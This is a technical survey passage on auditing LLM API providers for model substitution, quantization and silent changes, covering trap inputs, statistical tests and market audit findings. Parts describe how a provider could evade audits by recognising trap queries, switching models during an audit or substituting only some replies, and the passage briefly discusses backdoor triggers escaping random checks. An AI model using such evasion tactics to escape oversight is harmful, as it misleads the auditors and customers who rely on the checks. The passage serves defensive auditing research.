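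For the experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead measured the total variation distance between the old and new answers, averaged over five prompts with three new answers each. If each prompt's answers were split evenly between two options before a change and are all the same after it, the average distance is 0.5. An unchanged model reaches that score only if it happens to give three identical answers to every prompt, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. Sending five prompts ten times each also detected changes better than sending one prompt 50 times.

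Chauvin and colleagues altered the laboratory models, which had 0.5 to 9 billion weights, by training them further, removing weights, or adding random noise to the weights. B3IT had an average AUC of 0.9 across all models and alterations, at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A greedy version of Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the alteration was a single training step on one example.

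Chauvin and colleagues simulated other customers' traffic during these tests, so the unchanged models showed some benign variation. However, they altered only the weights, so the AUC does not measure how often a new GPU would set off the test. The test's null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, and they aim to detect any change, however small. They list GPU selection and versions of Nvidia's CUDA software among the changes that can affect outputs, so a provider that moves the promised model to newer GPUs could trigger a detection without doing anything wrong.

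The same sensitivity makes it risky to find border inputs on the reference and use them on another provider. A prompt that was a border input at one provider had 2.4 times the odds of being one at another provider of the same model. For different models the ratio was 1.07, which indicates almost no relationship. If every copy of the same model had behaved identically, its ratio would have been far higher than 2.4. Some providers ran the model at different precisions, so rounding may explain only part of the mismatch. B3IT is therefore better suited to detecting changes in a service over time than to showing that it runs the promised model. An auditor could use it as a cheap first check and send less sensitive traps when it detects a change.

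### Inputs that reveal the machine

When a model's top two labels for an input are nearly tied, the label it gives can depend on which machine runs it, even if the weights are identical. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme introduced such inputs as "boundary samples" in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021). They nudged an image towards the point where the top two labels tied, reversing direction whenever they overshot and taking smaller steps as they got closer. They made 100 attempts for each of three classifiers. Different processors gave different labels to 48 of the handwritten digits, 12 of the pictures of clothing, and 3 of the small colour photographs.

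In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) then searched for images that could single out one of four groups of processors. They succeeded with 70.5 percent of 400 clothing pictures and 28.25 percent of 400 colour photographs. The model initially labelled one picture a shirt with 95.59 percent confidence. After the search had altered the picture slightly, the model labelled it a coat on two older generations of Intel processors, but still a shirt on an AMD processor and four newer Intel generations. On every processor, the model's confidence was within 0.0002 percentage points of 50 percent.

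For an ordinary shirt picture, by contrast, Schlögl and colleagues show that two Intel processors and an AMD processor gave the same label, with confidences that differed only in the eighth decimal place.

Boundary samples make bad traps for substituted models, because an honest provider can fail them just by using older processors. They are meant for checking hardware, for example when a model is licensed to run only on certain machines. An auditor might also use them to identify a provider's processor, and then run the reference on the same kind. This works only if the auditor has access to every candidate processor beforehand and the provider is running the promised weights, since altering the weights would move the tie. Schlögl and colleagues did not test GPUs, and they found no boundary samples in a reasonable time for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

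Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) later succeeded on ImageNet with a better search, described in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*. They looked for images that a model labels differently depending on its mathematics library, the software that carries out operations such as matrix multiplication. They gave each library a different target label and adjusted the image towards both targets at once, which moved it to the border between the two labels. They also required every result to be a valid image, with whole-number pixel values.

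When four libraries ran on the same Intel processor, the search worked for 9 to 35 percent of images, depending on the libraries and the classifier. When one library ran on an Nvidia GPU and the other on an ordinary processor, it worked for 95 to 100 percent of the photographs in the two harder image collections. The success rates differed so much because the GPU also used different code for convolutions, the operations that scan an image for local patterns.

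These images lie in small pockets where the libraries disagree. Möller and colleagues measured the pockets in steps between neighbouring FP32 numbers. When both libraries ran on ordinary processors, the pockets rarely extended beyond 100 steps, far less than the smallest possible change in a pixel's brightness. When one ran on a GPU and the other on an ordinary processor, they could extend to 100,000 steps, or about one and a half brightness levels for a bright pixel. An ordinary photograph is therefore very unlikely to land in a pocket by accident, but a search for highly sensitive images can easily find one.

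To stop attackers from exploiting the pockets, Möller and colleagues add a tiny amount of noise, calculated from a secret key, to every input. For the colour photographs, this cut the attackers' success rate from 95 percent to zero between a GPU and an ordinary processor, and from 18 to 0.69 percent between libraries on ordinary processors. An auditor can adapt this defence to check a candidate image, by adding tiny random changes to it and discarding it if the reference's label changes.

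### How large should the margin be?

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how far from a tie a trap should be. Suppose the reference prefers the expected token by a margin m. On honest machines, rounding adds normally distributed noise to the margin, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the provider has modified the model, the modification adds a further random shift with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two combine to give a standard deviation of

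√(0.01² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.1005.

The answer flips when the margin falls below zero. If Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than z, an honest answer flips with probability Φ(−m/0.01) and a tampered one with probability Φ(−m/0.1005). The last two columns of this table assume that traps are independent and that the auditor accuses the provider after any failure:

| Margin | Honest answer flips | Tampered answer flips | Traps for 95% detection | False alarms with that many traps |
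|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 46% | 5 | 58% |
| 0.02 | 2.3% | 42% | 6 | 13% |
| 0.03 | 0.13% | 38% | 7 | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | under 0.0001% | 31% | 9 | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | almost never | 16% | 18 | almost none |
| 0.3 | almost never | 0.14% | about 2,100 | almost none |

At a margin of 0, honest and tampered models are equally likely to flip, so the auditor can't distinguish them from a single answer. At 0.03, honest flips are rare, but tampered flips fall only from 50 to 38 percent. Margins of 0.03 to 0.05, which are three to five times the standard deviation of the honest noise, work well here. At 0.3, the auditor needs about 300 times as many traps as at 0.03.

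B3IT can use ties because it repeats each prompt. The modification shifts a given prompt's margin by the same amount on every run, usually by much more than 0.01, so one token wins almost every time. When only the rounding varies with server load, both tokens keep appearing. But changing the GPU can also shift the margin by a constant amount and break the tie.

Now suppose the modification has the same standard deviation as the noise, 0.01, so the combined standard deviation is 0.014. At a margin of 0.02, honest answers flip 2.3 percent of the time and tampered ones 7.9 percent. An auditor who knew the honest rate exactly could tell these apart with roughly 150 traps, with false-positive and false-negative rates of about 5 percent. But if some honest providers use hardware with a standard deviation of 0.014 instead of 0.01, their answers will flip exactly as often as the tampered model's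 at every margin, so neither changing the margin nor sending more traps can separate them.

The noise in real models may be much larger than 0.01. Cooper and colleagues found a median shift of 0.063 between GPUs in BF16, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.09 if the shifts were normally distributed. A trap would then need a margin of about 0.3 to be three standard deviations from a tie. A modification that shifts margins by only 0.1 would be about the same size as the noise, so the auditor could not reliably detect it from single answers.

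### Choosing and testing traps

An auditor who has the reference can measure margins directly, even if the provider returns only text. The auditor runs many prompts through the reference, records the margin between the top two logits, and keeps the prompts whose margins are a few times larger than the honest noise. Suitable prompts are uncommon but easy to find. About one token position in 500 has a margin between 0.03 and 0.05, according to Cooper and colleagues' approximation with ρ = 0.1.

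For a closed model that doesn't return log probabilities, the auditor can estimate the margin by sampling from the developer's official service. If two tokens appear n₁ and n₂ times at temperature T, the estimate is

m ≈ T ln(n₁/n₂).

Auditors need far fewer samples to estimate a margin at low temperatures. For a margin near zero, reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes about 40,000 samples at temperature 1 but only about 100 at temperature 0.05. This assumes that the service applies low temperatures accurately and that its rounding noise is small. Chauvin and colleagues observed that many services behave differently at temperature 0 than their answers at slightly higher temperatures would suggest, so auditors should not treat the two settings as interchangeable.

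The answer should be short, ideally a single token, because each additional token may be a near-tie. An auditor who needs a longer answer should check every token's margin, or compare only the tokens whose margins are suitable.

Before using a trap, the auditor should run it on several honest set-ups with different GPUs, serving software and batch sizes, and discard it if the answer changes. A few runs won't catch every fragile trap. In the model above, a trap with a margin of 0.01 would pass ten independent honest runs about 18 percent of the time, so it is safer to set a minimum margin as well.

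The auditor also needs fresh runs to estimate the false-alarm rate, because every trap that failed in the earlier runs was discarded and the rest have a perfect record by definition. If 30 traps then all pass on ten set-ups that played no part in the selection, the auditor has 300 new results without a failure. If those results were independent, they would support a claim that the honest failure rate is at most about 1 percent. Traps that share a set-up are not fully independent, so the limit the auditor can claim may be higher.

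The auditor can estimate d, the chance that a substituted answer fails, by running the same traps on altered copies. These should include several alterations, such as a 4-bit copy, a smaller model and a fine-tuned version, because traps selected only for catching one 4-bit copy may miss a copy compressed differently. It also helps to draw the candidates from questions customers might ask, because a provider could easily spot the odd one-token prompts that are cheapest for finding border inputs.

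## How can traps be kept indistinguishable from ordinary requests?

Passing a trap is evidence about the customer's other requests only if the provider would have treated them the same way. A provider that recognises traps can pass the audit by answering them with the promised model while using a cheaper one for everything else.

Suppose the provider substitutes the answer to every request it doesn't recognise as a trap, and half of the substituted answers fail. If it recognises no traps, the auditor needs five for a 95 percent chance of detection. If it recognises 90 percent of them, the auditor needs 59, and if it recognises 99 percent, 598.

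A provider that mistakes 5 percent of ordinary requests for traps answers those honestly and still saves money by cheating on the other 95 percent, so making traps rare doesn't protect the auditor. But if traps look exactly like ordinary requests, a provider that wants to answer 90 percent of traps honestly has to answer 90 percent of all requests honestly.

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the provider can't tell audited requests from ordinary ones. The number of requests they need to audit doesn't depend on how many the service handles, but it would roughly double if the provider recognised half of the audited ones, and no number would be enough if the provider recognised them all.

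Questions from public benchmarks make poor traps because the provider can download them, recognize them when they arrive, and make sure that the promised model answers them. Reusing a secret trap carries the same risk, since the provider may have kept a copy. Repeating a prompt within one audit is also risky because the provider could notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to Gao and colleagues' test, which collects several replies to each prompt.

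### Sensitivity makes traps easier to recognise

Even new, secret traps can share a feature that distinguishes them from ordinary requests. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that such a feature is unavoidable if the traps are more sensitive to tampering than ordinary inputs.

Let F(x) be the probability that a trap is the input x, and G(x) the probability that an ordinary request is. Let s(x) be the chance that the answer to x changes when someone modifies the model in a way drawn at random from some set of modifications. The traps' extra sensitivity, Δ, is the average of s over traps minus its average over ordinary requests:

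Δ = Σₓ s(x) [F(x) − G(x)].

The total variation distance between the two kinds of input is

V = ½ Σₓ |F(x) − G(x)|.

F and G each sum to 1, so the positive differences F(x) − G(x) have the same total size as the negative ones. V therefore also equals the sum of the positive differences.

The theorem states that V is at least |Δ|. To prove it, we first drop every term in the sum for Δ where F(x) is smaller than G(x). Those terms are zero or negative, so dropping them cannot lower the sum. We then replace each remaining s(x) with 1, which cannot lower the sum either, because no probability exceeds 1. This gives the sum of the positive differences, which is V, so Δ ≤ V. Swapping F and G gives −Δ ≤ V, and therefore |Δ| ≤ V.

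Hoque and colleagues also express the result as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of traps and the share of ordinary requests that a provider identifies correctly. Guessing scores 50 percent, and the best possible rule scores (1 + V)/2. If tampering changes the answers to half of the traps and a tenth of ordinary requests, Δ is 0.4 and the best rule scores at least 70 percent.

The same proof limits how far an audit can understate substitution. If s(x) is instead the chance that the provider substitutes its answer to x, the share of answers substituted differs by at most V between traps and ordinary requests. Suppose an audit establishes that the provider substituted its answers to no more than 20 percent of the traps. It may still have substituted its answers to up to 60 percent of ordinary requests if V is 0.4, but no more than 25 percent if V is 0.05. This limit holds only if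 the provider decides from the request itself and ignores the account and the time of day.

To estimate Δ, Hoque and colleagues tested five published methods of crafting traps for image classifiers: He and colleagues' gradient search, IBSF, SDBF, PublicCheck and MiSentry. They used nine combinations of classifier and image collection, with 30 altered copies of each classifier. The alterations included fine-tuning, backdoors, quantization and the removal of small weights. On average, 7.1 percent of ordinary images changed label.

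| Method | Traps that changed label | Δ, all modifications | Δ, backdoors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Gradient search | 13.0% | 0.06 | 0.24 |

For all modifications together, these gaps guarantee that the best rule has a balanced accuracy of 53 to 71 percent. But V depends only on the inputs, so the auditor has to consider the kind of modification with the largest gap. The backdoor gaps raise the guaranteed accuracy to between 62 and 86 percent.

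The gradient search has the smallest gap partly because its traps worked poorly here. They changed label less often than ordinary images under four of the six kinds of modification. Under quantization, for example, 18.8 percent of the traps changed label, compared with 21.1 percent of ordinary images.

A small gap doesn't make traps safe, because the theorem gives only a minimum for how recognisable they are. Crafting can leave traces unrelated to sensitivity, and the gradient-search traps were among the easiest to recognise despite their small gap. On the other hand, the theorem shows only that a rule for recognising traps exists, and finding or applying it might take a lot of computation. In the experiments, when the provider knew the crafting method and filtered out the traps it recognised, all five methods needed more queries to reveal tampering than ordinary images did.

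The theorem also applies when an auditor chooses customers' real questions as traps because those questions have small margins. Their natural wording removes the most obvious difference between traps and ordinary requests. But if choosing them this way makes the answers more likely to change under tampering, V must still be at least as large as that increase.

### Choosing the checks after the replies arrive

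If the auditor picks checks at random from ordinary requests, F and G are the same, so V and Δ are both zero. No rule based only on the request can then separate checks from other requests.

A customer can use its ordinary requests as traps. It saves each request with its reply, settings and date, and later picks some at random to run through the reference. The provider can't tell which requests will be checked, because it has to answer before anyone has chosen them. The checks also cover exactly the traffic the customer cares about, sent from its own account.

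The customer has to choose at random which replies to check. A customer who checks only replies that look strange will find more mismatches than the calibration set predicts, even from an honest provider, because unlikely wording is one thing that makes a reply look strange.

When the provider cooperates, a design can apply the same principle inside the computation. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for running models on a network of independent machines, the machines commit to their intermediate results before the system draws the positions it will check. The machines also can't tell whether a request comes from a customer or a verifier.

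Replies to ordinary requests are harder to check than the answer to a short factual question, such as the height of a hill. They are long, so honest copies of the same model rarely produce identical ones, and most customers use random sampling rather than greedy decoding. Switching to greedy decoding for the audit would make the checks differ from the customer's other requests. The auditor therefore needs a test that accepts many possible replies and checks whether the provider's are typical of the promised model.

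### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed such a test for open-weight models. For each of 100 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, they request one reply from the provider and generate 100 from the reference. Each reply is at most 30 tokens long. Both sides use the same sampling settings, but the seeds don't have to match.

At each token of a reply, the reference ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least probable. The auditor scores the reply by averaging the natural logarithms of its tokens' ranks. Suppose a 30-token reply contains 27 tokens that the reference ranked first, two that it ranked second and one that it ranked fifth. The score is (2 ln 2 + ln 5)/30, or about 0.10. A higher score means that the reply contains more tokens that are unlikely under the reference.

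The auditor then works out where the provider's reply falls among the 100 reference replies:

r = (number with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 reference replies score lower, four score the same and U is 0.5, r is 0.64.

If the provider runs the promised model, its reply is another draw from the same distribution, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One value of r is little evidence, but 100 values should be spread evenly. If too many are close to 1, the provider's replies contain more unlikely tokens than the reference's do.

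To measure how uneven the values are, the auditor sorts them from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. Each bracket compares a value with where it would be if the spacing were perfectly even. Chance alone pushes ω² above about 0.46 in one audit out of 20, so accusing the provider above that level gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

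Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that substituted anywhere from none to all of their replies, and averaged the detection rate over all these shares. A useless test would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate, and a nearly perfect one would score close to 1. Gao and colleagues' test had the same budget of 100 requests, which it spent on ten replies to each of ten prompts:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Gao and colleagues' test |
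|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank-based test often detected 4-bit copies but was no better than guessing for two of the three 8-bit copies. Even its best score leaves a lot of room to cheat. A test would score 0.64 if it were useless when less than about 38 percent of replies were substituted and perfect above that share.

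Larger changes were easier to detect. When the simulated provider added hidden instructions meant to disable the model's safety training, the rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 in all six cases. It also detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 500 examples.

It raised slightly too many false alarms when only the GPU differed. With the reference on an A6000, it flagged honest copies running on an A100 in 6 to 9 percent of audits, instead of the intended 5 percent.

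Zhu and colleagues didn't test a provider that knows the full method. Such a provider can't tell which requests are checks, but it might use the cheaper model only where both models would write much the same reply. That would be hard to detect, although the customer would also lose less, since it would be overpaying for nearly the same text.

### When the provider substitutes only some replies

Tests that compare whole distributions lose power quickly when most of the replies are genuine. Let H(r) be the share of ranks below r if the provider substitutes everything. If it substitutes a share c, the share of ranks below r is

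(1 − c) r + c H(r),

which differs from the honest value, r, by c [H(r) − r]. The test squares these differences, so the signal shrinks with c². Zhu and colleagues show that for small differences, the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to this squared signal. Substituting a fifth of replies instead of all of them therefore makes the auditor send about 25 times as many prompts, and substituting a tenth means about 100 times as many.

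Gao and colleagues' test also relies on a squared difference between distributions. Zhu and colleagues report that Cai and colleagues showed providers can evade detection by substituting replies at random.

Honest variation makes partial substitution even harder to detect. Providers may set their own default temperatures, penalties and instructions, all of which shift the distribution of replies. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that differences in standing instructions alone can make tests that compare text wrongly flag honest services. When *API-TAIL* calibrated the rank-based test and Gao and colleagues' test to accept a range of such settings, neither ever detected 10 percent substitution with 200 requests.

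*API-TAIL* instead looks for individual replies that are out of place. The auditor sends ordinary prompts, receives one reply to each, and runs each reply through the reference once. If the reference gives the token at position t a probability qₜ, the surprisal of that token is −ln qₜ. The reference's probabilities also determine how large the surprisal should be on average, Eₜ, and its variance, vₜ. The score for the whole reply is

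z = Σₜ (−ln qₜ − Eₜ) / √(Σₜ vₜ),

or how many standard deviations more surprising the reply is than a typical one.

An unusual temperature or penalty shifts the scores of all the replies together, so the auditor recalculates the scores with the temperature that brings their total closest to zero and counts how many are still above 3. The threshold comes from 16 to 19 honest configurations. In one test with 200 requests, the auditor accused the provider if more than seven replies scored above 3. A provider that substituted a tenth of its replies would send about 20 from another model, and roughly eight of those would have to score above 3 for the auditor to accuse it.

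With 200 requests and 10 percent substitution, this method detected the cheating at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the promised model, which was also the most similar to it. When that release ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long replies, the method almost never detected it, even with 400 requests. When replies were short, the method also missed 4-bit services in about 99 percent of audits or more. It is much better at detecting a different model than a compressed copy of the promised one.

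Crafted prompts can also detect partial substitution. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang and colleagues asked services for random numbers and strings, because different models' supposedly random outputs are skewed in different ways. For pairs of models that a pilot study had shown to be distinguishable, they detected 30 percent substitution 85 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent.

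*Betting against the simulator* (2026) describes an auditor that chooses each prompt based on earlier replies. In simulations where the provider diverted 30 percent of all requests, or half of those about colours and numbers, the auditor's fastest version needed 23 to 50 requests to detect the diversion. Choosing prompts this way took up to 61 percent fewer requests than picking them at random, mainly because the auditor learned to ask for a colour more often. Customers rarely ask for colours or random digits in normal use, so these savings depend on the provider not looking for audits.

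### What ordinary requests cost

Ordinary inputs are less sensitive than traps, but how much less depends heavily on the modification. In Hoque and colleagues' experiments, quantization changed the labels of 21 percent of ordinary images and 66 percent of SDBF traps. At those rates, an auditor would need 13 ordinary images or three traps for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one change, if the provider did not recognise the traps. Fine-tuning the last layer changed the labels of 0.24 percent of ordinary images and 21 percent of SDBF traps, so the auditor would need about 1,250 ordinary images or 13 traps.

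Text replies partly offset this loss because each contains many tokens. By Cooper and colleagues' approximation, about one position in 500 has a margin between 0.03 and 0.05, so an ordinary 500-token reply contains one on average. An auditor who checks each token with a method such as Karvonen and colleagues' therefore gets some sensitive positions without choosing a sensitive prompt. This works best if the customer already uses greedy decoding or the provider shares its random seeds.

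Some modifications to a model rarely affect ordinary requests. *Trust from afar*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested how many queries it takes to detect altered copies of GPT-2, an early language model. The copies included fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored versions, and one that switched models to evade audits. Ease of detection depended more on the distribution of the challenges than on the kind of modification. The switching version passed challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. A backdoored version passed every ordinary distribution of challenges, but one query written with the backdoor's trigger in mind revealed it.

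Random checks are a poor defence against such a backdoor. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1 percent chance of including it. An auditor who worries about backdoors should add crafted probes, but has to guess what the trigger looks like. These probes don't replace the ordinary checks, because the provider may pass them all by recognising them.

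*Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can rule out a switch of models during an audit, and proposes adding cryptographic proofs. If the auditor chooses the checks after the replies have arrived, such a switch is much harder to time, but the auditor still has only some probability of detecting it.

Checking ordinary requests can also take a lot of computation, whereas an auditor can prepare a set of fixed traps once and use it on many providers at the same time. The rank-based test needs 10,000 reference replies (up to 300,000 tokens) to check 100 replies (3,000 tokens) from one provider. *API-TAIL* generates no reference replies for the prompts it audits, and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU for 200 requests. The provider charged less than $0.16 per audit. Both methods need the model's weights, so neither works for closed models.

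Using real requests as traps can compromise privacy, because a customer's requests may contain medical records, unpublished code or other people's messages. A customer that runs the reference on its own machines doesn't have to show them to anyone new, but one that hires an auditor or queries a second provider does. Public conversations such as those in WildChat avoid this problem, but the provider can download them too, so it could recognize any that are used word for word, just as it could recognize questions from a public benchmark. An auditor could write new requests in the same style, although they might differ from real traffic in ways that are hard to notice.

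The auditor also needs privacy, because a provider that knows which account belongs to the auditor can give that account the promised model whatever its requests look like. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation's independence or results if the evaluators lack privacy, and that current methods do too little to protect it. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the auditor reveals itself to the provider after each reply. This is too late to change that reply, but the auditor should assume that the provider will remember the account.

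## What have such checks found in services on the market?

Since 2024, several research groups and one model developer have tested services that anyone can pay to use. All found some that did not match the reference, but most could not establish why. They usually count endpoints. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider, so a provider that sells four models counts four times.

### Llama services in 2024

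In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine providers, covering four of Meta's Llama models. As a reference, they ran Meta's published weights in both a 32-bit format and FP16.

They used a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections of text could have come from the same source. For each of 25 snippets of Wikipedia, they collected about ten continuations from the provider and ten from the reference. Let k be the number of positions at which two continuations of the same snippet have the same character. The test statistic, before scaling, is

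(average k between two reference replies) + (average k between two provider replies) − 2 × (average k between one of each).

If both collections come from the same model with the same settings, all three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero. If two reference replies share 90 characters on average, two provider replies share 110, and a reference reply and a provider reply share 85, the statistic is 90 + 110 − 170 = 30. To learn how large the statistic can get by chance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew both collections from the reference.

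They repeated the test on ten samples per endpoint, and an endpoint failed if its replies differed from both versions of the reference in at least half of them. The smaller models also had to pass with programming and chat prompts. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed at least one test:

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
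| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together (4 each) | 12 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Rounding is unlikely to explain the failures, because the test is too coarse to detect it. In simulations with Llama 3.1 8B, the test detected a 4-bit copy every time but an 8-bit copy only 7 percent of the time, barely above the 5 percent false-alarm rate. Some of the 20 endpoints that passed may therefore have been running compressed models. All four of Together's endpoints passed, although the company disclosed that it quantized models.

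Different settings are a much stronger innocent explanation for a failed test. Fang and colleagues, who designed a competing method, applied Gao and colleagues' test to services they knew were running the right model. It raised one false alarm in 16 trials under ordinary conditions, but 29 in 30 trials across six other set-ups, most of which added hidden instructions or retrieved documents, or changed the temperature.

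Perplexity's replies fit this explanation. Gao and colleagues print three of its continuations of a reference to a book. All three give the same publisher and year, while the three from Meta's weights vary. They conclude that Perplexity's replies were less varied than those from Meta's weights. A lower temperature than they requested would have this effect, but so would further training or a different model. An auditor could run Meta's weights at several lower temperatures to see whether any reproduces Perplexity's replies.

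Gao and colleagues did not share their results with any provider before publication, so no provider could offer an explanation in the paper. The researchers disclose that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded Together.

### Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B with the greedy version of Token-DiFR, which measures how far each returned token falls below the reference's top-ranked token. They sent each provider 2,000 prompts and scored about 500,000 tokens of its replies. For comparison, they scored four local copies: one in BF16, one with 8-bit weights, one with an 8-bit cache and one with 4-bit weights.

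Groq scored between the BF16 copy and the copy with an 8-bit cache, which fits its advertised precision. SiliconFlow, which advertises 8-bit weights, scored close to the 8-bit copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference.

Karvonen and colleagues read the replies from Cerebras and DeepInfra and found that both providers were using an older Llama chat template with an older standing instruction. They think this accounts for much of the difference, but did not measure how much. Running the reference with the old template would test this. If the scores then fell to the level of the BF16 copy, the template would explain the whole difference. They give no specific explanation for Hyperbolic.

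DeepInfra's endpoint for this model had passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests in 2024, while Groq's had failed the one with programming prompts. The audits' tests differ too much to show that either service changed, but a provider's result in one audit does not reliably predict its result in the next.

### Services that change without notice

Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, for border inputs, which are prompts on which a model's top tokens are nearly tied. They found at least one on 78 percent of the endpoints. This search showed where their method could work, but it did not show which services were running the promised model.

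The monitoring covered 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days and compared each endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones. Each day, each endpoint received up to five border inputs, three times each. A change counted as lasting if the answers stayed close to the old mix for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. The monitoring found eight lasting changes, on about 15 percent of the endpoints.

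Together's public changelog confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion weights. The substitution was deliberate but disclosed, and the replacement was twice the size, so the aim was probably not to save computation. A customer who never read the changelog would still have received a different model under the old name.

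Two more of the changes affected the model DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. The provider Together had announced on 23 January that it was redirecting requests for the same model to a newer version, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have done the same. New GPUs or serving software could explain any of the unconfirmed changes, and less sensitive traps would have helped to rule out that explanation.

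### Moonshot's checks on sellers of Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2 and sells access to it in competition with other vendors. In 2025 it began testing those vendors and publishing the results. Karvonen and colleagues report that in early results some vendors reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to the official service.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests tool calls, in which a model asks another program to do something, such as run a search. It sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and compares the replies with the official service's. Precision (P) is the share of the vendor's tool calls that came on requests where the official service also made one. Recall (R) is the share of the official service's tool calls that the vendor matched. The main score combines them:

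F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The official service doesn't match itself perfectly, because the model samples its replies at random. In repeated runs, it averaged an F1 of 84 percent for the September 2025 version of the model, known as K2 0905, and 76 percent for K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80 and 73 percent. A separate measure gives the share of tool calls whose format is valid. These are some of the results for K2 0905 on 15 November 2025:

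| Set-up | Tool calls made | Valid format | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official service | 1,274 | 100% | 84% (average of repeated runs) |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM software | 1,325 | 76% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Of 12 outside vendors, only Groq and Nebius fell below the F1 threshold. For K2 Thinking, two of 11 fell below it. NovitaAI missed it by less than a percentage point, and Chutes scored 68 percent.

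Chutes's tool-call counts are more informative than its F1 score. Chutes made tool calls on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while the official service made them on 1,958. Together with the F1 score of 68 percent, these counts imply that Chutes called a tool on about 98 percent of the requests where the official service did, and on about 85 percent of those where it didn't. A wrong setting or prompt that made the model more likely to use tools would explain this at least as well as a smaller model would.

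The set-up behind the vLLM result has had problems before. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a contributor describes running the genuine K2 0905 weights on vLLM and getting only 218 valid tool calls, about 17 percent of the official number. The contributor found three faults: the software left out the marker that shows where the model's reply begins, turned empty messages into a list that the template pasted into the prompt as text, and discarded tool calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual form.

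After Moonshot corrected the template, the same weights made 1,007 valid calls and reached an F1 of 83.6 percent, which is about how closely repeated runs of the official service match each other. In many of the 318 calls that were still invalid, the model tried to use tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's own service has an extra component, the Enforcer, that blocks such calls as the model writes them.

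A vendor that ran the published weights unchanged could therefore do worse than the official service. AtlasCloud, Baseten, Together and Volc each had valid formats on 72 to 73 percent of calls, close to the rates for the open-source programs SGLang (73 percent) and vLLM (76 percent). The most likely explanation is that these vendors ran similar software without an Enforcer.

Moonshot's test is much better at finding bad installations than at catching determined cheats, because they could recognise its requests. Moonshot has published half of the requests, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a third-party version of the test, includes the official answers.

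Moonshot has since replaced this test with a broader one, released alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks. One confirms that the vendor enforces the right settings, and the others cover reading text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The mathematics check uses long answers because they reveal cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

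Moonshot investigated odd scores for K2 Thinking and traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to new models so they can test their installations before customers use them, and it plans a public leaderboard.

### Relay services

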